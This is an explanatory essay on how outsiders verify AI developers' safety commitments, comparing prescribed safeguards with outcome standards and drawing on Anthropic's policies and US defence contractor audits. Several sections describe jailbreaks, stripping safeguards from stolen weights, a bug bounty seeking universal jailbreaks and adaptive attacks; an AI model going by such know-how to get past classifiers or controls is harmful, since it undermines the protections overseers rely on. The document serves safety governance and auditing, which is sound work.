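# Verifying AI Safety Requirements: Prescribed Safeguards and Outcome Standards

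## Two ways to write a safety requirement for AI developers

A safety requirement for an AI developer is a rule, set by law or by the company's own policy, that obliges the developer to limit some danger from its models. The most important rules here concern severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A rule can name the measures the developer must take, such as getting a second person's approval before anyone copies a model's files. It can also name the result the developer must reach, such as a very low chance that terrorists get hold of the model, and let the developer choose the measures. The facts an outsider must establish to verify compliance depend heavily on which way the rule is written.

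Companies wrote many of the early rules for themselves. Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counted twelve companies with such policies by December 2025. All twelve policies covered deployment (the release of a model to users). Eleven covered the security of the model's files, and eight set conditions for halting development.

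### An if-then commitment about weapons advice

Many of these policies rest on if-then commitments, which require safeguards Y to be in place if a model has capability X. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, added that the developer should delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year can sign the same commitment as people who think they will never arrive, because it requires little until the capability appears. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea with METR, and disclosed that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who is Anthropic's president.

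His worked example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the skill to make such a weapon, and fewer still have both the skill and the desire. A model that could coach a novice by looking at photographs and diagnosing what went wrong would enlarge that group considerably.

Karnofsky calls the "if" part a tripwire. It is tripped when the model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. A substantial chance might mean anything above 10 percent.

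Under the "then" part, the developer may deploy the model only in such a way that "a determined actor would reliably fail to elicit such advice", and may store it only where a terrorist is highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy or even store the model until it can.

Each half addresses a known way around a developer's safeguards. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards and train it to stop refusing, so even a jailbreak-proof model offers little protection once its weights leak.

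Both halves describe results, without requiring the company to install a particular filter or guard the weights in a particular way. Karnofsky treated those measures separately, as ways to put the commitment into practice. For deployment, he proposed red-teaming, in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards and certify them only if their attempts fail. For the weights, he pointed to guidelines from RAND, an American research institute, on the security needed against different types of attacker.

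### The same commitment as a list of measures

A rule-writer who preferred to prescribe the measures could choose from several familiar ones. A classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. An access control is a technical limit on which people or programs may use a system or read a file. Two-party authorization requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. The right-hand column below shows how the "then" part might read with these measures, using illustrative wording that is not taken from an actual policy.

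| | Outcome wording, after Karnofsky | Prescribed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | A determined actor reliably fails to get weapons advice from the model | A classifier screens all inputs and outputs and blocks those it flags |
| Storage | A terrorist is highly unlikely to obtain the weights | Access controls restrict who can read the weights, and two people approve any export |
| If the developer is not ready | It neither deploys nor stores the model | It neither deploys nor stores the model |

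A company could meet either requirement without meeting the other. It could run the classifier on every message and still give weapons advice to a user who kept rephrasing a request until it got through. Or it could prevent users from getting weapons advice without a classifier, for example by removing the relevant knowledge from the model, and so meet the outcome standard while breaking the rule that requires one.

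Published wordings often fall between the columns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates if-then commitments with nearly the same trigger, but its "then" part lists enhanced security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. These are types of measure, and "enhanced" does not specify how much security is enough. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is an outcome, but the wording sets no level for it.

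A list of safeguards can also be worded so loosely that it commits a company to nothing, in which case an outsider could never show that the company had broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one framework for saying that its safeguards "may include" monitoring, user verification and bug bounties, without committing to use any of them. The framework scored 50 percent for how precisely it defined its deployment measures and 25 percent for proof that the measures would suffice.

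### Three types of requirement

Scholars of regulation drew these distinctions long before they were applied to AI. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies. It defines a design standard as one that specifies exactly how a firm must comply, and a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and lets the firm choose the measures. It treats the two as ends of a spectrum, since most actual rules give firms some discretion but limit it.

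A prescribed safeguard is a named measure that a rule requires AI developers to take, much as a design standard does. An outcome standard, like a performance standard, sets the result and lets the developer choose the measures. A hybrid standard requires both named measures and a test of the result.

Another type of requirement is easy to overlook because it can resemble either of these. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe rules that make firms plan for and manage a risk without necessarily requiring any specific outcome. Massachusetts, for example, tried to reduce the danger from toxic chemicals by making manufacturers draw up plans to use less of them, rather than by setting emissions limits or requiring pollution-control equipment. Slides by Coglianese give "Engage in threat and risk analysis" as one sample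 rule of this type.

The AI version is a procedural commitment, a promise to carry out a process whatever the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has chapters on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for external review. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In the passage METR quotes, developers set the thresholds themselves.

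A procedural requirement to carry out red-teaming is easily mistaken for an outcome standard, but a developer meets it even if the testers break every safeguard. An outcome standard would require the safeguards to withstand the testing. Anthropic made this distinction in an early version of its policy, which Karnofsky quotes, writing that higher safety levels might require testers to fail at eliciting catastrophic risks, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

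Anthropic later moved away from strict if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, citing more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned, among other things, its commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He adds that Karnofsky argued for the change and now regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake.

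The company's main reason was that a developer that slows down alone may lose the lead to less careful rivals. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports another reason that bears directly on verification. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Rewriting the "then" part would not remove that incentive, because a company that never declares that it has reached the threshold would not have to install the classifier or achieve the result.

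### Checking compliance and reducing risk

Verifiability is how reliably an outsider can tell whether a developer has met a requirement. Validity is how much meeting the requirement reduces the risk that prompted it. A requirement can be high in one and low in the other.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, cite a strict ban on AI developers using racial variables as an example of a rule with poor validity. An inspector with access to a model's list of input variables could check compliance in an afternoon, but the model could still learn to discriminate through variables that correlate with race, such as zip codes.

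Karnofsky's storage clause has the opposite problem. It directly addresses the danger, because a terrorist without the weights cannot strip out the safeguards and run the model, but an outsider would struggle to establish that theft is highly unlikely. A year without a theft could mean that security was good, or that it was poor and nobody competent had tried to steal the weights. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead make the general point that a regulator can measure smokestack emissions continuously, but for rare catastrophes somebody has to predict performance, usually with a model that relies on many assumptions.

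Much of the difference in how easily safety requirements can be verified comes from how precise they are, and outcome standards can be precise too. The same authors compare two rules for vegetation beside railway track. One requires that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", the other that it "remains at least three feet away". Both are performance standards, since neither tells the railway how to cut the plants, but an inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure. A prescribed safeguard, on the other hand, can be vague, as "enhanced security" is. Precise rules can also miss the hazard they are meant to prevent, since dry brush four feet from the track can still burn.

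Surface compliance with procedural commitments, such as publishing a risk report, tends to be easy to verify. The validity of these commitments depends on what managers do with the process. The record from other industries is somewhat encouraging. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with pollution-planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning rules. But Coglianese and Nash thought the gains were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for such rules to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

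### Who is checking

Verifiability also depends on which outsider is checking. Members of the public see what a company publishes, and much of that is self-attestation, the developer's own unchecked statement that it complies. If a company says that two people must approve an export of weights, for example, the public cannot test whether one person could export them alone.

An external reviewer is an organisation outside the developer that examines the developer's evidence and reports a judgement. It can see more, but when the review is voluntary, the developer largely decides how much. A paid reviewer may also want to be hired again, which could bias its judgement. Anthropic's policy has separate provisions on how to select reviewers and on when they work and what they can access. Karnofsky thought the long-run success of if-then commitments would probably depend on whether enough qualified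 external auditors emerge and whether regulation backs the commitments.

A regulator can have legal powers that a hired reviewer lacks. Coglianese and Crum suggest that the law could require firms to give officials access to their risk documentation and training information. They also warn that regulators usually know less about the technology than the firms do, so access alone may not be enough.

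Rival companies have a different reason to check compliance, because safeguards take time and money and a developer that uses them wants to know that its competitors do too. Karnofsky suggested that voluntary policies could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a developer outside the commitments came close to building more capable models. But a company has less reason to show its security arrangements or unreleased models to rivals than to any other outsiders.

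### The two claims in dispute

The argument for prescribed safeguards is that an outsider can check each item on the list. The usual reply is that lists invite box-ticking, in which a developer meets the letter of a requirement without achieving the intended risk reduction. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead report a stronger objection from their workshop, that a prescriptive standard can be a "fig leaf" over uncertainty because nobody may have examined what level of safety the prescribed measures deliver.

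Outcome standards aim at what matters, but critics object that the evidence comes from the developer's own tests. Where nobody can measure the outcome directly, the developer may offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. One workshop participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own models and data as favourably as possible without intending to deceive. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, doubt that regulators could often test general-purpose AI models against outcome standards. They also note that firms required to disclose test results may learn to score well without doing as much about the underlying problem. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes how truck-engine makers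 allegedly did something similar with emissions tests in the 1990s.

There was little evidence from older industries to show which approach works better. As of 2003, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead had found no systematic empirical study comparing performance standards with other kinds of regulation, despite searching the academic literature and asking colleagues around the world.

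## How outsiders check a prescribed safeguard

An auditor examining a safeguard tries to establish whether it exists, whether it operated throughout the period under review, and whether it works. The US Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General uses almost the same test. Its report *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) describes a security assessment as testing whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

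A rule might require two people to approve any export of model weights. The control exists if the export system refuses a request with only one approval. It operated if the system refused such requests all year, even when an engineer needed to move files in a hurry. It is effective if someone who wants to steal the weights fails. An auditor can establish that the control exists by inspecting the system, and that it operated by reviewing the records. Effectiveness is harder to establish because it depends on who might attempt a theft, what other routes they could take and how carefully the second person reads each request.

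When a rule names a specific safeguard, it is easier to check that the safeguard exists and is operating, because the auditor and the developer both know beforehand what evidence would count. Naming the safeguard doesn't make it easier to check whether it is effective. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats effectiveness as a separate assessment that developers make after putting a safeguard in place, using methods such as red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to people who report weaknesses). It adds that components that work correctly on their own can have new vulnerabilities when combined. An auditor could therefore confirm that every safeguard on a list is in place and still miss a vulnerability created by combining two of them.

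The reliability of a check depends on how closely the auditor looks. Defence contractors that hold sensitive information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The US Department of Defense (DoD) defines Basic, Medium and High assessments of compliance. In a Basic assessment, the contractor scores itself. The *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives the result a confidence level of "Low" because the score is self-generated. In a Medium assessment, government staff review documents and discuss them with the contractor. A High assessment adds what the department's assessment centre, DIBCAC (2020), calls "over-the-shoulder" validation. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be for the auditor to watch an engineer try to export the model weights with only one approval, instead of reading the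 policy that forbids it.

### Access controls

To check who can read the weights, an auditor starts with the storage system's configuration. The system usually grants permission to groups, so the auditor expands each group into individual names and compares them with the staff records. Everyone on the list should still work at the company and should have a job that needs the weights. Somebody without permission then tries to open the weights file while the auditor watches.

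The comparison with staff records catches failures that a written policy would never reveal. In a 2022 audit of ten academic and research contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that four had not disabled accounts after long periods of inactivity. The office's earlier *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that three of ten contractors did not limit each user's access to what their duties required.

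A configuration check only covers the day the auditor does it. One contractor in the 2019 audit had not set up its network for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, in addition to a password or PIN. The company switched it on during the audit and sent a screenshot of the new settings. The screenshot was good evidence that the control now existed, but it didn't cover the months before. To check a whole period, an auditor needs a history of configuration changes that the system's own administrators cannot alter. Otherwise an administrator could grant a friend access, remove it the next day, and then show the auditor a list with no trace of it.

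Even with a good history, the auditor sees only the copies of the weights that the developer knows about. A forgotten backup or a researcher's test copy has its own permission list, or none. An attacker who steals an authorised employee's login also gets through a correctly configured control.

Auditors and the organisations they review sometimes disagree about whether a control exists. In the 2022 audit, a defence research office insisted that a contractor had met the requirements for encrypting workstations and protecting removable media. The DoD Office of Inspector General replied that the contractor was relying on physical security, which was not enough to reduce the threat from insiders. Requiring a specific measure leaves less room for this dispute than requiring an outcome, but a company can still claim that another measure is just as good.

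### Two-party authorization

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Each grant should therefore leave a record of two identities, a reason, and start and end times.

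An auditor can check that the two identities in those records belong to different people, since one person with two accounts could approve their own request. The approval should come before the access, and the access should end when the permission expires. The auditor can also ask an employee to try to get access without a second approval. The attempt should fail and appear in the log. If it isn't logged, the log is incomplete and the auditor should trust the rest of it less.

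Emergency overrides need a separate check. A company may keep an account that can make changes without approval when a system breaks and no approver can be reached. The auditor needs a list of every such account, each time it was used, and who reviewed that use afterwards. Anthropic's report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work, so some bypasses existed in May 2025. The report does not include how many there were or whether any gave access to the weights.

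The records are weakest as evidence that the second person considered the request before approving it. A colleague who approves everything within five seconds produces the same entries as a careful one, except for the time stamps. An auditor could check the time stamps or how often approvers refuse, or have an employee submit a few requests with bad justifications to see whether they are approved.

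### How many records to check

If a person has to read thousands of approval records, the auditor will probably take a sample. Suppose a share *p* of exports skipped the second approval, and the auditor picks *n* records at random. Each record has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the probability of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

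| Share of exports that skipped approval | 100 records | 300 records | 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

If a fraction *p* of exports skipped approval, an auditor must, as a rule of thumb, check about 3/*p* records to have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation. An auditor who finds no violations in 300 records can be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 percent of exports skipped approval, but some may still have done so.

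Checking a random sample of records is good enough for expense claims, but it is much less reassuring for model weights, because a thief needs only one export. If exactly one export in a log of 1,000 lacked approval, a random sample of 300 would have only a 30 percent chance of including it. Because approvals are structured data, a short program can compare every export with its approval. The auditor can then use sampling only for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the stated reasons were believable. The auditor should choose the sample, and the developer should not know in advance which records it will contain.

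Reading more log entries won't help an auditor find an export that the system never logged, such as an engineer's copy of the weights made with a maintenance tool that keeps no record. The auditor has to look elsewhere, for example by comparing the logged exports with network traffic or a cloud provider's bills for outbound data, or by searching the code for other routes to the files.

Gaps in logging are common enough to matter. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten requirements that DoD assessors most often found unmet at contractors. Three of them concern logs: reviewing which events to log, analysing the records, and sending an alert when logging fails, without which a company may not know that its log is incomplete.

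### Classifiers

If a rule requires a classifier to screen all inputs and outputs, an auditor has to identify every route by which people can reach the model. Users may go through an app, a programming interface or a cloud partner, and staff may have internal tools. For each route, the auditor can compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier scored. If the model answered ten million and the classifier scored nine million, one million went unscreened. The auditor can also test whether the classifier is connected to a route by using that route to send a message the classifier should block.

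Legitimate exemptions complicate the count. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers' restrictions because some legitimate science overlaps with dangerous topics. It vets these users by hand, considering whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policies and how well it protects information. An outsider could check that every exempt account has a vetting record and that nobody else is exempt. The classifiers' scope also matters, because a classifier for biological weapons alone would satisfy a rule that required only "a classifier". At launch, Anthropic's classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the capability threshold behind them also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

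The classifier an auditor examines in March may also have been replaced by June. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, which is good practice but makes audits go out of date sooner. A dated version history would solve most of this problem. It should include the blocking threshold, the score above which the classifier stops a message. A developer with many complaints about wrongly blocked messages could raise that threshold and let more through without changing the classifier.

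An auditor who has done all this knows that a classifier is running, which version it is, and which traffic it covers, but not whether it works well. A filter that blocked a single banned word could pass all of these checks. To distinguish it from a strong classifier, somebody has to attack both and compare the results, which is a test of the outcome. Through its own red-teaming and bug bounty, Anthropic found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and said it had found effective remedies for them.

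Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy includes a promise that is partly a prescribed safeguard and partly an outcome standard. The company promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it launched in 2025. An outsider can check that the classifiers exist, but to compare their robustness, the outsider would need to run the same attacks on the old and new systems, which is possible only if the company has kept the old one working. The tests would also need to include new attacks, because a developer can train a classifier to block the attacks it already knows.

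Cryptography can strengthen the evidence about which software a company approved. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, and its build process also verifies signatures. An auditor can use a signature to check whose key signed a change and whether anyone has altered the code since. In principle, hardware could also provide evidence about which software is running. A processor would sign a measurement of the program it has loaded, and an outsider would compare that measurement with the approved version. But the signature would cover only the machines in the scheme, and it would not show whether a classifier is effective.

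### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company activated these protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model needed them, but could no longer rule that out.

The ASL-3 security standard was mostly an outcome standard. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". "Most attackers" included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but excluded states that target the company specifically and insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic said it had met the standard with measures that included more than 100 new controls, and it described a selection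 of them.

The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored. Because a large model's weights fill a very big file, this limit makes them slow to steal. For example, a one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the security team far longer to notice and cut the connection.

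An outsider could confirm this control unusually well, by reading the limit and timing the transfer of a large dummy file. The auditor could also partly assess its effectiveness by using the result to work out the minimum time that a theft over the network would take. That estimate would not apply to a thief who compressed the weights or carried them out on a disk. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time, to the point where copying the weights undetected would be very difficult. Its description did not include a figure for the limit.

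The table below lists suggested checks that an outsider with access to the company could make on some of the other protections. Anthropic's report does not describe an auditor carrying them out.

| Protection | Possible check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control over access to weights | Compare every access with its approval, watch a solo attempt, list all bypasses | Whether approvers think about requests, and whether unlogged routes exist |
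| Only approved programs run on staff computers | Try to run a harmless unapproved program on a random selection of laptops | Whether an attacker could misuse an approved program |
| Extra review of sensitive code changes | Check signatures and reviewers' names for each change | Whether reviewers would spot malicious code |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Compare request counts, send test messages, inspect exemptions | Whether a determined user could get past them |
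| Bug bounty for jailbreaks | Inspect reports, payments and repair dates | Whether the most skilled attackers took part |
| 5 to 10 percent of staff in security | Compare the payroll with job descriptions | Whether the staff are good at the work |

Even a figure as simple as the share of staff working in security depends on how jobs are classified. Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles". Because that is only slightly above 5 percent, an auditor would want to know which jobs counted as adjacent.

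People outside the company could confirm much less. They could see that the bug bounty existed and ask for evidence of the security certifications Anthropic listed, several of which required outside audits. Those certifications cover general information security and management, and holding one does not show that an auditor examined a particular ASL-3 control. Anthropic also said that third-party audits of its initial ASL-3 design had produced important suggestions for improvement. A design audit can find a missing control, but it cannot show that the controls later operated.

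Anthropic's current policy also allows the specifics of the 2025 list to change, though it commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. The policy no longer ties future capability levels to lists like this one. If the company replaced two-party control, an auditor would have to judge whether the replacement was equally robust, rather than just check whether the original was still in place.

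### What inspectors found at US defence contractors

US defence contracting is a well-documented case of outsiders inspecting controls that companies had vouched for themselves. Since October 2016, a clause in DoD contracts has required companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information to implement the NIST list or have a plan to do so. Companies bidding for a contract had to attest that they complied or would comply. Government assessors verified this only "in some instances", according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

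For the 2019 audit, the Inspector General's staff selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with DoD contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 whose contracts had expired, that did not hold the relevant information, or that kept it on government systems. They then added one contractor from an earlier audit, for a total of ten. At one that used government equipment, they looked only at a security incident. They found deficiencies at all nine others.

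Seven contractors did not enforce multifactor authentication, and seven did not enforce strong passwords. Eight had inadequate rules for locking accounts. Six had not fixed known weaknesses in time, and six had not protected information on removable media. The multifactor authentication figure is the most informative, because the NIST list explicitly names that measure. It may be too low, since the detailed findings list nine contractors with at least a partial gap. The password and lockout figures are more debatable. The DoD's chief information office rejected the auditors' recommendations on both, saying federal rules did not allow the department to demand so much.

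Staff at two of the contractors objected to multifactor authentication, which their contracts required. A system administrator at one said it was a financial hardship for small businesses. An official at the other thought it unnecessary because the building had strong physical security.

The sample was small and the auditors did not draw it at random, so these figures don't give a failure rate for all 12,075 contractors. Still, this result would be unlikely if most contractors complied. Even if only half did, nine contractors picked at random would all be deficient about once in 500 tries. Later audits found similar problems. Of the ten research contractors in the 2022 audit, five did not use automated controls to restrict removable media and two did not encrypt workstation hard drives. The Inspector General's 2023 summary covers 29 contractors in five audits. In all five, the auditors concluded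 that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance with the requirements.

A self-reported score can be far from accurate. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104 in January 2021 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company corrected the official record only in June 2023, three months after a government subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The law firm Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* adds that the company had implemented only 22 percent of the controls at the time of the consultant's review. This was a fraud case that began with a whistleblower, so it is probably extreme. But the government had the score of 104 on file for more than two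 years and could not have detected the error from the score alone.

In nearly all of these cases, the safeguard was missing or not operating, which is supposed to be easy to check. An inspector could have discovered the missing multifactor authentication by watching somebody log in, but for years hardly anyone checked whether the measures were in place and working.

### Certification, and its suspension

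The DoD responded to the 2019 audit by setting up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and revised it in 2024, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.) Companies with sensitive defence-related information would need an assessment by an accredited private firm every three years, or by government assessors if the information was among the most critical. Between assessments, a company would affirm once a year that it still complied, so evidence that safeguards were operating continuously would still come largely from the company.

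The scheme also needed trustworthy assessors, and enough of them. In January 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General reported that the department had no quality check to ensure that the accreditation body authorised only firms that met all the requirements. GAO found that the department had not documented what it would do if there were too few private assessors. GAO also gave the estimated cost of an assessment as $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. About three-quarters of the companies in the defence industry are small businesses.

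In July 2026 the Pentagon halted the plan before third-party certification became a general requirement. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that self-assessments would continue. Government-led evaluations also continue. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of those who responded to the department's request for comments supported the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the scheme should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. Contractors were still largely assessing themselves then, and they do not seem to fully trust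 their scores, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* describes.

Cost should be a much smaller obstacle in AI. The DoD relies on about 200,000 companies, many of them small, while there are only a few frontier AI developers, and the largest could pay for a thorough inspection every year. Finding inspectors could be harder, since they would need to understand both computer security and how frontier models work, and the developers are competing to hire the same people.

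## How outsiders check an outcome standard

An outsider checking an outcome standard has to use a test that stands in for the real event, and then infer the risk from the test result. An inspector can check a prescribed safeguard directly, for example by watching an export system refuse a request that only one person has approved, but can't watch terrorists fail to get weapons advice from a model.

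Suppose a rule requires that determined attackers reliably fail to get harmful advice from an AI model. To judge whether a developer complies, somebody has to define the attacker and the harm, decide how often the attacker may succeed, choose and run a test, and estimate the real-world risk from the result. The developer usually makes most of these choices. An outsider who only repeats the test can check whether the developer reported the result correctly, but not whether the test was suitable or the result good enough.

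### Naming the attacker and the harm

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and advises developers on how to test them. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. For example, a usage policy might forbid users to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The institute would have the developer turn this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so, and state which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. A test of the model can show that the developer has failed to meet this requirement, but not that it has broken the usage policy, which binds only users.

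*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a specific attacker, a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards that stop this person might not stop a group that includes a trained chemist, and a finding of compliance would give a regulator no evidence about the group. To check the choice of attacker, an outsider needs the developer's written account of the threat and enough knowledge of the field to notice who is missing from it.

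The choice of harm matters just as much. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's red-teaming lead, reports that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The developer had focused its effort on the biological requests, and a claim that the model's safeguards were strong would have been fair only for those.

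### Setting the acceptable level

Before a test result can settle whether a model is safe enough to release, someone must choose a measure of how well the safeguards work and a threshold on that measure (AI Security Institute, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*). Most published thresholds are illustrations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of treating a risk as unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a 0.1 percent probability over the deployment period for catastrophes that might involve thousands of deaths. If that period is a year, the second threshold is 10,000 times as high as the first.

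Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objects that companies have not rigorously justified the numbers they use to define a catastrophe. A developer could argue for defining it by a higher death toll so that its system falls into a lower risk class. An outsider can't check a threshold by repeating a measurement, because the threshold reflects a judgement about how much risk other people should bear. That seems a good reason for a legislature or regulator to set it, instead of the developer, who sets it in company policies. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators typically set thresholds where safety rules have legal force.

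### Choosing a test

A developer can run a fixed collection of known attacks, use software to generate new ones, or pay skilled people to try to get past the safeguards. The AI Security Institute accepts all of these as evidence and recommends that third parties either gather this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

A fixed collection of prompts is the easiest test for an outsider to repeat, since it requires only the prompts and access to the model. It is also the least realistic, because a real attacker changes approach after a failure. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on two models. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks that relied on a fixed disguise, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted as they went. *IH-Challenge* (2026) had 127 remote workers refine their attacks step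 by step, which it describes as more realistic than using a static dataset. But two groups will never try exactly the same attacks, so an outsider who repeats a test with adaptive attacks may get a different result even if everyone is honest.

Testers may also have good reasons for secrecy. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the questions in advance could train its safeguards on them. But everyone else then has to trust the institute's results instead of reproducing them. The institute did not intend those results to certify a system as safe or unsafe, so a regulator that wanted such a judgment would have to make it itself.

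### Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming exercise

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 people and estimated that 183 actively took part. Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind prototype classifiers, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report.

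The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

Anthropic trained a version of the model to answer everything and turned the typical contents of its answers into a marking scheme. A language model used the scheme to mark the testers' answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

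None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Anthropic's mean estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

| Step | Anthropic's choice | What a reader would need to redo it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Volunteers with suitable experience, time and ethical judgement | A new group with comparable skills |
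| Harm | Ten questions about weapons | Experts to compare the questions with what an attacker would need to know |
| Acceptable level | No report answers all ten questions in at least half the detail | A reason to think that this level keeps the risk low |
| Test | Attacks on a prototype, with automated marking | The prototype, the unguarded model and the marking schemes |
| Effort | An estimate from usage logs and testers' own reports | The logs and survey answers |
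| Real-world risk | A simple model of a task with many steps | Evidence about how real projects succeed or fail |

A reader of the paper can examine the definitions, the pass mark and the reasoning. The paper also reports partial successes, which makes it more informative than a bare statement that nobody broke the system. But a reader can't confirm the number of hours, the marks, or the decision to exclude 28 reports as not applicable. An external reviewer with the logs and the unguarded model could check all three.

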